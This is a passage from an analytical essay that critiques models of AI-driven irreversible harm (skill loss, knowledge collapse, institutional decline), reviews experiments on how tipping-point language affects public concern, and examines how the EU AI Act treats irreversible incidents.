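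Kulveit and colleagues, who published the conference version of their argument as a position paper, use no equations and locate no threshold. They describe a form of lock-in in which people would still exist and could still object, but nobody with power would need to listen. The main uncertainty is whether voters would act while their votes still counted. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose their influence. That is a lot to assume, because AI companies need reliable electricity, chips and paying customers, which a society in decline might not supply.

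### Silicon Boundaries

In March 2026, Thomä and Caldecott, in *Understanding, anticipating, and managing the societal instability*, tried to turn worries of this kind into a list of limits. Their report launched a joint programme of the University of Oxford and Theia Finance Labs. They define *Silicon Boundaries* as thresholds at which the benefits of AI and related technologies, including social media, no longer outweigh their contribution to social instability. The boundaries fall into nine categories:

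- information integrity and shared reality
- social cohesion
- political stability
- economic participation
- physical and mental health
- safety, security and the state's monopoly on violence
- financial stability
- rights, consent and dignity
- environmental sustainability

Thomä and Caldecott model their silicon boundaries on the planetary boundaries framework, in which Earth scientists set limits for nine natural processes, such as climate change and freshwater use. In 2025, the scientists judged that humanity had crossed seven of them. Those limits refer to measurable quantities, such as the concentration of carbon dioxide. Thomä and Caldecott have no equivalent yet. One of their diagrams gives 1.5°C as the boundary for carbon but has question marks for silicon, and they describe the thresholds as "under preparation". A later programme page, Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *Silicon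 Boundaries*, refers to 45 individual boundaries but gives no value for any of them.

The report's numbers describe possible damage, not how much AI use would push a society past a tipping point. For instance, Thomä and Caldecott put mental health costs at about 2 per cent of American GDP and suggest that this could double in a pessimistic scenario.

The definition also combines two different ideas, net harm and self-reinforcing change. A technology can do more harm than good without starting a self-reinforcing process. For example, a sixth hour of daily screen time may make someone miserable, but they can stop tomorrow. Thomä and Caldecott say only that crossing a boundary can trigger non-linear change and, "in some cases", irreversible tipping points. A Silicon Boundary is therefore closer to a proposed policy threshold than to a tipping point. The press release made a stronger claim in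 its headline, *AI could push society past points of no return, new research warns* (2026).

In that release, Thomä says that the boundaries can move, because strong institutions and good regulation let a society absorb more AI. This is plausible but makes the boundaries hard to test. If a country passed a proposed boundary and remained stable, a defender could say that the boundary had moved. The programme plans to develop indicators over three years, and their values would need to be fixed in advance to count as evidence. AI agents that run on blockchains or other distributed systems, one of the listed dangers, are already close to strictly irreversible because nobody has a single off switch for them.

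### The critical capability K*

Jeongju Park, Musu Kim and Sekyung Han, engineers at Kyungpook National University in South Korea, do give a number. In *The enrichment paradox*, H is people's skill, from 0 to 1, and D is the share of tasks they hand to AI. Skill changes according to

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD.

The first part describes learning. People learn at the rate α, but only from the tasks they still do themselves (1 − D), and progress slows as they near mastery (1 − H). Learning is also proportional to H + ε, the skill they already have plus a small constant that lets complete beginners learn. The second part describes forgetting, which occurs at the rate β and increases with delegation. In a companion equation, people delegate more when the AI's capability, K, exceeds their own skill, and more still when others around them delegate.

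Better AI therefore leads people to practise less, which makes them worse and gives them another reason to delegate. Park and colleagues simulated 100 people for 200 steps at different values of K. Average final skill stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 at a K of 0.85, to 0.16 at 0.90 and to 0.05 at 0.95. They call the point where skill falls fastest K*, and estimate it at about 0.85. To place real systems on this scale, they divided AI scores on three knowledge and professional exams and a coding test by expert human scores. The result was 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. If both the threshold and this measure are right, AI passed K* more than three years ago.

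Park and colleagues found a K*, the value of K at which skill falls most steeply, for every combination of settings they tried. This is unsurprising, because any falling curve has a steepest point. The steepness is more informative, since raising K by 0.01 at K* lowers skill by about 0.12. But the position of K* seems to depend on where the simulation starts. The simulated people begin with a skill of about 0.8 and delegate more when the AI is better than they are, so a threshold slightly above 0.8 is to be expected. In another version, described in the paper's supplement and run without random variation, people who start with a skill of 0.95 and delegate 2 per cent of their tasks keep nearly all their skill at any K below 1. Park and colleagues call K* a hypothesis derived from the model.

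### Relearning from zero

The irreversibility comes from the factor H + ε. Suppose that ε is zero, the AI has disappeared and α is 0.05, as in the paper. Someone with half of full skill gains 1.25 percentage points in the next step (0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5). Someone with 1 per cent of full skill gains about 0.05 points. Someone with no skill gains nothing, however long they practise, because the equation multiplies their effort by zero.

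The table shows how long recovery from zero takes, with no AI available, if beginners can learn something.

| Allowance for beginners (ε) | Steps to reach half of full skill | Steps to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | never |
| 0.001 | 138 | 182 |
| 0.01 (the paper's value) | 92 | 135 |
| 0.1 | 45 | 84 |
| 0.25 | 29 | 61 |

If ε is even slightly above zero, recovery takes a finite time instead of never happening. Recovery is also possible if ε is zero but some skill survives. With 1 per cent left, skill returns to 50 per cent in 92 steps. A society with textbooks, retired practitioners or foreign teachers would rarely start from nothing.

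The supplement gives about 2,000 steps for recovery to half of full skill when ε is 0.01. That number is 1/(αε), the time people would need to reach full skill if they kept learning at their initial rate, but in the equation learning speeds up as skill returns. Elsewhere the paper gives 78 steps, which matches a start from 1 per cent skill.

The paper's baseline rates also do not support its claim that a decade of delegation would take centuries to undo, because at those rates skill takes about as long to recover as to lose. With complete delegation and a β of 0.03, skill falls from 100 to 1 per cent in 154 steps. Without AI, it climbs back to 99 per cent in about 168 steps.

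Dependence could still last, because people in the model keep delegating while the AI is available and better than they are. To escape, they would have to do without it until they could outperform it. If K reaches 1, full dependence is the only stable outcome. This lock-in comes far more from people's unwillingness to give up a useful tool than from an inability to learn.

### The collapse of shared knowledge

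A society might lose shared knowledge as well as individual skill. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model this loss in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. A good decision requires both general knowledge, such as how bonds work, and knowledge of one's own situation, such as how much risk one can bear. People who study finance learn both and add a little to what the whole community knows. An AI agent that recommends a portfolio gives them less reason to study. Each investor may make better decisions, but shared knowledge shrinks, and each person who stops studying bears only part of the harm.

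If people readily cut their effort, the model has two steady states, one with plenty of general knowledge and one with none. More accurate AI makes it easier to fall into the state with none. Above a certain accuracy, the high-knowledge state no longer exists, and general knowledge collapses whatever its starting level. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider AI systems that generate some new knowledge without human effort. General knowledge can then still collapse, but not to zero.

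The conclusion of Acemoglu and colleagues' model depends on how readily people cut their effort, and *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that nobody has measured this. It also disputes the model's assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves cite protein design as a field where AI has advanced science.

The tipping point in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues can be reversed by restricting AI. According to a summary by the MIT Stone Center, a government would first impose a temporary moratorium on AI agents, until public knowledge had recovered past the tipping point, and then permanently cap the agents' accuracy. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* calls this remedy politically infeasible and favours better ways of pooling knowledge that people have checked. In the model, better pooling always raises welfare, and it does not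 require making AI less accurate.

### A threshold that the equation guarantees

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) applies similar reasoning to governments. *Policy myopia* means attending to visible crises while neglecting slower, larger risks. Sahoo expects advanced AI systems to direct officials' attention to whatever is most dramatic. Officials would then delegate more decisions to keep up, experts in prevention would leave, and the government would become less able to question the AI's recommendations. Sahoo argues that below some level of human capacity, rebuilding would take more resources than any institution would be willing to commit.

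In the simulation, capacity C changes each year according to

C next year = C × (1 − δD − α),

where D is the share of decisions delegated, δ is the loss from delegation and α is the loss from disuse, which applies in years when the capacity lies idle. Sahoo ran the model with slow, medium and fast rates of loss. The table adds two calculations that assume complete delegation and disuse from the start. One is the time until capacity falls to 10 per cent. The other is the level at which capacity settles if institutions also rebuild 5 per cent of what is missing each year through hiring and training.

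| Setting | δ | α | Years to threshold (Sahoo) | Years to 10% capacity | Capacity settles at, with rebuilding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.03 | 0.02 | 40–50 | 45 | 50% |
| Medium | 0.08 | 0.09 | 15–20 | 12 | 23% |
| Fast | 0.15 | 0.15 | 8–12 | 6 | 14% |

Sahoo concludes that because a threshold appears in all three settings, it is "not an artifact of specific parameters". This is true, but only because the equation has no term that can raise capacity (C). As long as people keep delegating or leave their capacity idle, the equation multiplies C by a number below 1 every year, so C must eventually fall below any threshold above zero. The rates affect only how long this takes. At a loss of half a per cent a year, C would reach 10 per cent after about 460 years.

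A proper test of robustness would change the model's structure. If capacity can rebuild modestly, it stays above 10 per cent in all three settings. It might still fall below a higher threshold, but Sahoo does not state where the threshold lies. One chart shows capacity recovering under the most ambitious reforms, which the printed equation cannot produce. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026), a model of how AI assistance erodes people's ability to adapt, derives its collapse point from its law of how that ability grows. This is sounder than choosing a threshold afterwards, but the growth law is still an assumption that needs checking against data.

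Sahoo's historical check is weak. By his classification, American federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024. He describes this as a fall from about 86 to 52 per cent of all federal spending, which cannot be right because the federal budget runs to trillions of dollars. The percentages make sense only as shares of the prevention and crisis spending he counted. The decline also happened without advanced AI running the government, so it shows at most that prevention budgets may fail to recover after a crisis.

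### Skill loss among people who use AI

Park and colleagues took their rates of forgetting from four studies of people who relied on AI or older automation. The table gives the results as they report them.

| People | Result | Rate of loss in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Students with unrestricted GPT-4 | 17% lower than a control group on exams without AI, after four 90-minute sessions | 4.7% a session |
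| 19 experienced endoscopists | 21% relative fall in the rate at which they found adenomas, after 12 weeks with AI | 2% a week |
| Users of satellite navigation | correlation of −0.68 between use and spatial memory over three years | 1% a month |
| Airline pilots | 38% failed basic tests of situational awareness after long use of autopilots | 0.2% a month |

The student experiment, by Bastani and colleagues, has the strongest design because it includes a control group. But the students were still learning the material, so they probably failed to gain a skill rather than lost one. The way students used AI also mattered. Another group had a version of GPT-4 that gave hints without answers, and their exam results did not suffer.

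The study of endoscopists is better evidence of lost ability, because these doctors already knew how to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues compared results before and after the doctors worked with AI, so another change during those months could explain part of the drop. Nobody knows whether the decline would continue. At the model's rate of 2 per cent a week, the doctors would lose 65 per cent of their ability within a year.

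The other two figures are harder to use. Park and colleagues turn a correlation into a memory decline of about 30 per cent, but a correlation does not measure how much memory anyone lost. They also treat a 38 per cent failure rate among pilots as a 38 per cent loss of skill, reasoning that the pilots had previously mastered the tasks. But the same line of research found that pilots kept their manual flying skills fairly well.

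Park and colleagues fitted each rate to a single result, so any steady decline would fit equally well. They also fitted the model to mathematics scores from 15 countries, using internet access as a stand-in for delegation, but concede that this does not establish a cause. The evidence on shared knowledge is also indirect. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* cites a 25 per cent fall in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. However, a programmer who asks a chatbot instead may still learn the answer.

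These studies make some loss of skill plausible, but none of them tests irreversibility, which would require taking the AI away and measuring how quickly people regain the skill.

### Acting before anyone finds the threshold

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, doubt that regulators can wait for such evidence. They treat AI and its surroundings as a complex system, in which many parts interact and a small change can have large effects. For example, an algorithm that predicts house prices can influence those prices and then learn from the result. A flaw in one widely used model can spread to every product built on it. The paper calls for regulators to intervene early and on a large scale, to keep revising their rules, and to accept less complete evidence when harm could spread fast. It proposes no numerical threshold.

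The main argument for early action in these models is that when harm spreads from one system to the next, each period of waiting multiplies the damage, while the cost of precautions often grows by the same amount each period. Suppose damage starts at 1 and doubles every month, and precautions cost 5 a month. After six months, the damage is 64 and the precautions have cost 30. If the damage levels off at 20, however, the precautions cost more than they save. The cost of precautions can also compound, through lost innovation.

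This reasoning fits a faulty trading program connected to many markets better than it fits a slow loss of skill. In Sahoo's equation, the yearly loss shrinks over time. At the medium rates, capacity falls by 17 percentage points in the first year and by about 3 in the tenth. In the model of Park and colleagues, however, the decline reinforces itself, so early action matters more if their model is right.

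Park and colleagues suggest requiring people to do some work without AI. With K at 0.90, one day in five without AI raises their final skill from 0.16 to 0.31. The paper describes this as preserving most human capability, but keeping just over half would take two days in five. American aviation regulators already recommend more manual flying. A hospital could schedule sessions without AI, whether or not a threshold exists, and compare its doctors' results with and without the tool. If the gap took longer to close after each interruption, that could be an early sign that the doctors were losing the ability to recover.

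## Experiments on how people respond to tipping-point language

Oldenburg and Papyshev suspect that talk of an inevitable AI future narrows the policies that governments consider, but they did not measure how readers respond to it. Climate scientists have had a similar argument since at least 2006, when an editorial in *Nature* warned that a focus on tipping points might lead to fatalism. Researchers have since tested some of these claims on members of the public.

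### The dispute over climate tipping points

In *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) argue that the phrase lumps together changes that behave differently. The loss of an ice sheet is irreversible and self-reinforcing, but it is not abrupt on a human timescale. Arctic summer sea ice, the first climate tipping point scientists proposed, seems to shrink in proportion to warming, and its loss seems reversible.

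They also object to the word "point", because it implies that a single threshold exists, even if nobody knows where it is. One review put the threshold for a collapse of the Atlantic currents that carry warm water north between 1.4 and 8 degrees of warming. In some climate models, however, the currents collapse in one run but not in another with identical emissions. If the real ocean behaves like that, research will not find an exact temperature at which the currents collapse. Barnett's hidden thresholds could be like this too. For example, whether someone steals a dangerous model depends partly on luck, so there may be no exact level of risk at which the theft becomes certain.

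Another complaint is that people mistake policy targets for physical thresholds. Governments agreed in Paris to try to limit warming to 1.5 degrees, mainly because of evidence about economic harm and the danger to vulnerable people. Yet Kopp and colleagues found many references to "the 1.5 °C tipping point", and research from 2017 found the same confusion among participants in international climate negotiations. People who expect a catastrophe at 1.5 degrees may stop believing scientists when none arrives, or decide that nothing is worth doing once warming passes that level.

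Finally, Kopp and colleagues doubt that the urgency leads to action. Governments tend to act after an event that everyone recognises as a crisis, as New York City did when it invested in climate adaptation after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. Tipping points rarely produce such an event. Robert Kopp told Grist, an environmental news site, that nobody will ever announce "Today is the day the West Antarctic ice sheet is collapsing." As a test, he and his colleagues ask anyone who wants to govern tipping points to name the actions a government would take if, and only if, it knew that one was close. For most climate tipping points, they say, the only proposals beyond cutting emissions faster are forms of geoengineering, such as reflecting sunlight away from the Earth.

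People can also use the phrase to argue for opposite policies. During a climate conference in December 2023, the head of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, warned that pressure against fossil fuels might "reach a tipping point with irreversible consequences". Campaigners at the conference might have wanted the pressure to reach that point.

Tim Lenton of the University of Exeter, who helped establish the idea in climate science, told Grist that the critique misrepresents his and his colleagues' efforts to clarify the term. He said tipping points are real and that, in his experience, the framing helps people understand the risks. But the existence of tipping points doesn't settle how people react to hearing about them, and personal experience is weak evidence. The critics also lack strong evidence about these reactions. They describe their claims about fear, defeatism and lost credibility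 as hypotheses for others to test, but maintain that the evidence of confusion is already strong enough to justify different wording, such as Kopp's preferred term, "potential surprises".

Lenton (2025), in *Why some tipping points may be positive for the planet*, keeps the term but also applies it to beneficial changes. He cites the rapid uptake of electric vehicles and solar power as evidence that societies can tip in ways that might prevent the worst effects of climate change. This is a sensible answer to the charge of fatalism because it pairs the threat with something people can do.

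Milkoreit and Willcock (2025), in *Governance of Earth system tipping points*, argue that uncertainty about where a threshold lies strengthens the case for precaution when the effects of crossing it would be severe and irreversible. Their account partly passes Kopp's test. Northern Europe is planning for a warmer climate, but a collapse of the Atlantic currents would make the region much colder, so planners need measures that work either way. But the preventive measure they consider most important is a rapid end to greenhouse gas emissions, which governments already have other reasons to pursue. They concede that growing attention to tipping points since 2023 has not yet produced the policies they think necessary.

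Some people who study tipping agree with some of the critics' points. Börner (2026) agrees in a preprint that ambiguous or overly narrow definitions cause confusion, and proposes a definition based on lasting, nonlinear change in a system under outside pressure. Ritchie, Huntingford and Cox (2025), in *Climate tipping is not instantaneous*, add that crossing a critical threshold does not automatically commit a system to tipping, because the outcome also depends on how long the system stays past the threshold. A tipping point and a point of no return can therefore come at different times, so someone who declares it too late as soon as the threshold is crossed may be wrong.

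### Abrupt and gradual warnings compared

*Tipping points ahead?* (Formanski, Pein et al., 2022) reports the most direct test of the wording, a 2020 experiment in Germany that randomly assigned 381 people to four groups. One group read that unchanged emissions would bring abrupt changes once warming passed certain thresholds, and that "tipping points in the climate system will be reached". Another read that the same emissions would bring continuous change and a constant rise in temperature. Both messages ended with the same warning that the changes might exceed what civilisation and nature could adapt to. These two groups then watched a line climb across a graph, either straight or curving upwards. A third group read the basic facts and the warning without a description of how the change would unfold, and the fourth read nothing.

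The table gives the average answers on scales from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Abrupt change | Gradual change | No path described | No message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of abrupt change if emissions continue | 5.57 | 4.81 | 4.49 | 4.79 |
| Overall risk from climate change | 5.67 | 5.64 | 5.62 | 5.62 |
| Harm comes all at once, not over time | 2.84 | 2.72 | 2.73 | 2.71 |
| Control over the climate if emissions continue | 1.94 | 1.93 | 2.10 | 1.99 |
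| Negative feelings about climate change | 6.36 | 6.28 | 6.34 | 6.24 |

People who read about tipping points believed the claim, since they rated abrupt change as clearly more likely. But they were no more worried than the other participants, and they felt no less able to help, individually or together with other people. One side of the dispute had expected the wording to alarm people into action, while the other had expected it to make them feel helpless.

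The question about control is a poor measure of helplessness because it was about how much control people would have if nobody reduced emissions. Almost everyone answered "very little", which is the correct answer under that condition. The separate questions about people's power to make a difference are more useful, and they also showed no significant difference between the groups.

The null result rules out an effect much above a third of a standard deviation in individuals' risk ratings, but not a small one. The gap in perceived risk between the abrupt and gradual groups was 0.03 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.23 to 0.29. Formanski and colleagues also report that the ratings were about 81 times as likely if the groups did not differ as under their alternative hypothesis. This is strong evidence against the sizes of effect that the alternative treated as plausible,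 but weaker evidence against a very small effect.

The participants were also unusual. Two thirds were in their twenties, more than two thirds were women, and most were already very worried, which left little room for the message to raise their concern. The message was abstract. It did not name an ice sheet or forest or give a date, and the graph for abrupt change showed a smooth curve.

### A very small rise in concern

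Nadeau, Milkoreit and colleagues (2024), in *Missing the (tipping) point*, used a larger and more varied sample of 851 Norwegian adults. Half read a text about climate tipping points that covered abruptness, irreversibility and how one change can set off another. The other half read a text of similar length about climate change in general. Before and after reading, everyone answered the same questions about how concerned they were, how serious they thought climate change was and whether action was needed.

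Afterwards, the tipping-point group was slightly more concerned, with a reported effect of 0.14 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.00 to 0.27). Another calculation in the paper gives a difference between the groups of 0.08. With an effect of 0.14, a randomly chosen reader of the tipping-point text would be more concerned than a randomly chosen reader of the other text about 54 times in 100, compared with 50 if the texts had the same effect. Most of the change came from people who moved from agreeing that they were concerned to completely agreeing.

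This result is compatible with the German one. An experiment needs about 800 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.14. Formanski and colleagues had 86 people in the group that read about abrupt change and 87 in the group that read about gradual change, so they would probably have missed such an effect. Nadeau and colleagues had about 425 in each of their two groups, which gave them a roughly even chance of detecting it. A result that only just reaches statistical significance in a study of that size could also be a fluke or an overestimate.

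The Norwegian text combined several features of tipping points, so nobody can tell which of them caused the rise. Nadeau and colleagues suggest that the permanence of a loss may worry people more than its speed. When they asked participants for an example of a tipping point, 46 of the 153 who responded mentioned irreversibility in some form, and only eight mentioned nonlinear change. An earlier survey found that international policymakers were also most concerned about irreversibility. Neither finding proves that permanence worries people more, since people can name a feature without being moved by it. But the idea matters for AI because Barnett and others base their case more on permanence than on speed.

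Only 13 per cent of the Norwegian participants could give a correct example or feature of a climate tipping point, and 52 per cent reported little or no familiarity with the term. The three-minute text may therefore have had to explain the concept as well as change people's minds. Although small, the effect on concern would matter in a close referendum if it carried over to voting, which nobody has shown. If it carried over in full, an even split would become about 56 to 44.

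### Doubt, fear and willingness to act

In *Public perceptions of climate tipping points*, Bellamy (2023) surveyed a nationally representative British sample of 1,773 people. Respondents were doubtful that humanity would respond effectively to climate change, and significantly more doubtful about its response to tipping points. Critics of tipping-point language sometimes cite the survey as evidence that such language discourages people.

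The survey was not an experiment, however, and people who expect less success may be right, because a collapsing ice sheet is harder to deal with than a gradual rise in temperature. Their doubt did not turn them against action either, since every response to tipping points that Bellamy asked about received strong support.

The specific emotions people feel may also matter more than whether a message is alarming. *Fear motivates and dread stalls*, another British study, asked people about ten emotions they happened to be feeling. People who felt fear tended to support climate policy more, but people who felt dread did not. These emotions were not responses to a climate message, and the study did not test whether fear caused the support. Still, the results suggest that an experimenter who groups both feelings as "fear" could miss effects that go in different directions.

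Longer and more vivid experiences have produced mixed results. Formanski and colleagues describe a field experiment in which people became more concerned and more willing to act after watching *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), a disaster film about abrupt climate change. Follow-up studies had inconsistent results. In a later study, scientists and campaigners involved in climate negotiations played a game that simulated talks about tipping points. According to Nadeau and colleagues, the numerical results showed no significant change, possibly because the players were already very concerned, but the players' comments suggested that their concern had risen.

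Formanski and colleagues also measured willingness to donate, because people can state concern without giving anything up. They entered participants in a lottery for a €50 voucher and let them promise part of it to an environmental organisation. People who had read about either abrupt or gradual change promised about €7 more on average than people who had read nothing. The two messages did equally well, so a specific forecast may have mattered more than a threshold. The increase was an exploratory result that barely reached significance, and a much larger American experiment gives reason to doubt it. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* tested ten well-known messages on 13,544 people. Most of the messages shifted attitudes by between 1 and 4 percentage points, but none reliably increased donations.

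### Headlines about catastrophic AI

The corresponding dispute in AI is whether warnings of extinction distract people from harms that AI already causes. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits.

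Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained by far the larger concern. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim, in which a person has a fixed amount of worry and directs it at the most dramatic danger.

The concern that warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms is more plausible for officials, who have limited time and money, than for survey respondents, who can rate both problems as serious without choosing between them. Hoes and Gilardi's results show that voters would not necessarily push officials to neglect present harms, but officials might neglect them anyway. A researcher could test this by giving people, ideally legislative staff, a fixed budget to divide between the two problems and seeing whether the headlines changed the division.

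Their experiments also varied the topic people read about, whereas the German experiment varied how a single danger would unfold. A headline about a predicted catastrophe need not mention a threshold, and some irreversible losses fall far short of extinction. The results therefore don't show whether irreversibility changes people's views once they are already thinking about a particular AI risk.

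### What carries over from climate to AI

The climate experiments give some reason to expect that people can accept that a threshold exists without becoming more worried or feeling helpless. They also suggest that one short text will have a small effect. An AI company or campaign group probably won't transform public opinion by using the phrase "point of no return", and a single article probably won't spread the despair a critic might expect.

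The size of the effect is harder to generalize to AI. Most of the German participants were already alarmed about climate change, whereas Hoes and Gilardi found much less concern about existential risk from AI than about its immediate harms. Views about catastrophic AI risk may therefore have more room to move in either direction.

Warnings about climate tipping points and about gradual warming both lead to the same main advice, to cut emissions, but belief in the same AI threshold can lead one person to want a halt and another to want to race. If a message persuaded 8 per cent of people to support a pause and another 8 per cent to support a race, the average on a scale from "slow down" to "speed up" would not change, and the experimenter might wrongly report that the wording had no effect.

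Kopp and colleagues' warning about policy targets probably applies to AI as well. When a law limits training computation, people may mistake the limit for the level at which models become dangerous. If a developer exceeds it and nothing happens, people may conclude that the danger was imaginary. Kopp and colleagues cite research on false alarms in weather forecasting, but they present this loss of credibility as a hypothesis. The confusion between policy targets and danger thresholds is well documented in climate policy, even among negotiators.

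The experiments provide little evidence about resignation. The messages in the German study described what would happen if emissions stayed the same, which left readers free to think they could still change the outcome. A claim that AI has already passed the point of no return tells readers that they can't, so it might well produce the helplessness that the German researchers did not find.

Legislators also differ from survey respondents because they hear from companies, party leaders and voters, and their choices have consequences. Formanski and colleagues and Nadeau and colleagues measured opinions in the same sitting as the message, whereas the public debate over AI has gone on for years. Small effects might accumulate with repetition, or people might stop listening, and opponents will respond with warnings of their own. The record of the phrase "tipping point" in climate policy is not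 encouraging, as Milkoreit and Willcock's concession indicates, although weaker international cooperation could explain the slow response equally well.

### How to test the wording directly

A better experiment would describe one AI development, such as the release of a model that can break into computer systems, and change only the description of how the harm unfolds. Participants would read one of four versions:

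| | Harm that people can undo | Harm that nobody can undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Builds up slowly** | more attacks each year, until better defences reverse the trend | more attacks each year, with no way back |
| **Arrives at a threshold** | a sudden wave of attacks, followed by recovery | a sudden wave of attacks, with no recovery |

This separates permanence from speed, which the Norwegian text combined. Every version would give the same probability of harm and the same first-year damage. Otherwise, readers might respond to "nobody can undo it" only because they assumed the initial damage was worse.

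More groups could read the sudden, permanent version with one sentence added. Some would read that the threshold lies ahead, some that experts disagree about whether it has passed, some that it has probably passed, and some that a rival country is about to reach it first. Researchers could then test the arguments for restraint, resignation and racing separately.

The questions should measure support for a pause, faster development, ordinary regulation and emergency powers on separate scales, along with concern about present harms and belief that action can still help. A real choice would be more informative than another rating. Participants could divide a payment between organisations that campaign for and against a pause, or decide whether to send a message to their representative. Researchers should show half the participants a rebuttal during the following month, then survey everyone again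 at the end of it.

The experiment would need about 800 people in each of the four main versions, or 3,200 in total, to detect an effect as small as the Norwegian one between any two of them. Testing whether permanence matters more when the change is sudden would take about 1,600 people per version, or 6,400 in total, if that difference is the same size. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more people than that across their three experiments. A smaller experiment with legislative staff would miss small effects, but it could show whether people who write laws interpret "irreversible" the same way voters do.

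## How laws and company rules treat irreversible harm

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, contains the word "irreversible", and officials have since had to work out what it covers. American states and AI companies have used other criteria, mostly the size of a harm or what a model can do.

### The two-day rule for infrastructure

According to the European Commission's *Article 3*, an official online copy of the Act's definitions, an AI failure is a *serious incident* if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

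- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- "a serious and irreversible disruption" of the management or operation of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Under the EU AI Act, companies that supply high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or in medical devices, must report serious incidents to national authorities. Disruption of infrastructure counts only if it is both serious and irreversible, while other kinds of harm can count even if they are reversible. The infrastructure wording is narrower than the Rio Declaration's, which covers damage that is serious *or* irreversible. Sunstein also requires both, but as a reason to take precautions, whereas the Act's reporting duty starts after the damage.

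Suppose an AI system that balances an electricity grid fails and blacks out a city for three days. If engineers restore the power and nobody suffers serious harm, the blackout does not qualify, because the disruption was reversible. The grid's operator would probably still have to report it under EU cybersecurity rules, which cover severe disruption whether or not it is permanent. But a blackout that long would usually hurt someone, and it would then qualify because it harmed a person's health.

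The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists signs that a disruption is irreversible, including the loss of patient or financial records that cannot be reliably reconstructed, contaminated water or soil, and damage that requires rebuilding physical infrastructure. A power substation counts if replacing it would take years, so "irreversible" here means very slow or difficult to undo. The guidance sets no minimum number of years, but it does set a threshold for property damage, which should exceed 5 per cent of the purchase price.

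A supplier must report an irreversible disruption within two days of learning about it, which is often too soon to know whether it is irreversible. A hospital might find out within an hour that its records are corrupted but need weeks to learn whether backups can restore them. Under the draft, suppliers who are unsure should send an initial report. This is a small precaution of the kind Barnett recommends, because it takes little effort and the supplier can correct the report later.

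Developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models have separate duties. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out most of the details, and companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. The table gives the longest a company may wait before its first report.

| What happened | High-risk AI systems | Most advanced models, under the Code |
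|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | no separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm | 15 days | 15 days |

These deadlines do not match how hard each harm is to undo. The Code gives companies ten days to report a death, which cannot be undone, and five days to report the theft of a dangerous model, which Barnett rates as almost impossible to reverse. The two-day deadline makes more sense as a way to stop a failure from spreading, since a report of a destroyed substation might lead other operators to switch off the same software.

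For property and the environment, permanence is only one factor in deciding whether harm is serious. Officials also consider, for example, the extent of environmental damage and the effect of lost property on people's livelihoods. A large oil spill could therefore count as serious harm even if the coast recovers.

The reporting rules also protect against the permanent loss of evidence, though this part doesn't use the word "irreversible". Suppliers must tell the authorities before altering a system in a way that could affect a later investigation into the cause of a failure. The draft mentions overwriting training data and changing log files. If a company overwrites the only record of what its system did, investigators may never find out why it failed.

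### Reversibility as a way to rank risks

The Act also uses reversibility before any harm occurs. Under Article 7, the Commission can add new uses of AI to the high-risk list. One factor it must consider is how easily people could correct or reverse the AI system's outcome. Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easy to reverse. If an agency's AI system wrongly denies someone welfare payments in breach of their rights, the Commission could not treat the harm as easy to reverse just because the agency can pay the arrears.

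The Act's central term for general-purpose models is *systemic risk*, defined as a risk that is specific to the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. This definition does not include reversibility. The Code repeats the three conditions as "essential characteristics" and adds six "contributing characteristics", including speed, the potential to set off other risks, and being "difficult or impossible to reverse". Under the Code, a risk is difficult to reverse if the resulting changes would take "extraordinary effort, resources, or time to remediate".

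Companies that sign the Code must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They use the contributing characteristics to help decide which other risks to add. For example, if a model might cause doctors to lose diagnostic skills, the difficulty of regaining those skills would be a reason for its developer to add that risk. But if older and simpler models cause the same loss, the risk is not specific to the most advanced models and does not qualify, even if the loss is permanent.

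Whether the harm is permanent has little effect on what the developer does after an incident. Signatories can treat an incident as "resolved" once they have assessed and reduced the remaining risk and repaired the harm "if possible". They must then submit a final report within 60 days. An incident can therefore count as resolved even if it left permanent damage, which is sensible because otherwise any incident that caused irreversible harm would stay open forever.

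The Code's preamble also endorses the precautionary principle, particularly for risks that science cannot yet fully assess. A preamble creates few duties, but this one asks companies to take account of where current trends in AI development and adoption are heading. The main text, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit working on AI risk, includes in its online edition of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of their models has reached so far. That estimate could give regulators some of the advance warning that Barnett says they lack.

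### Counting deaths and dollars

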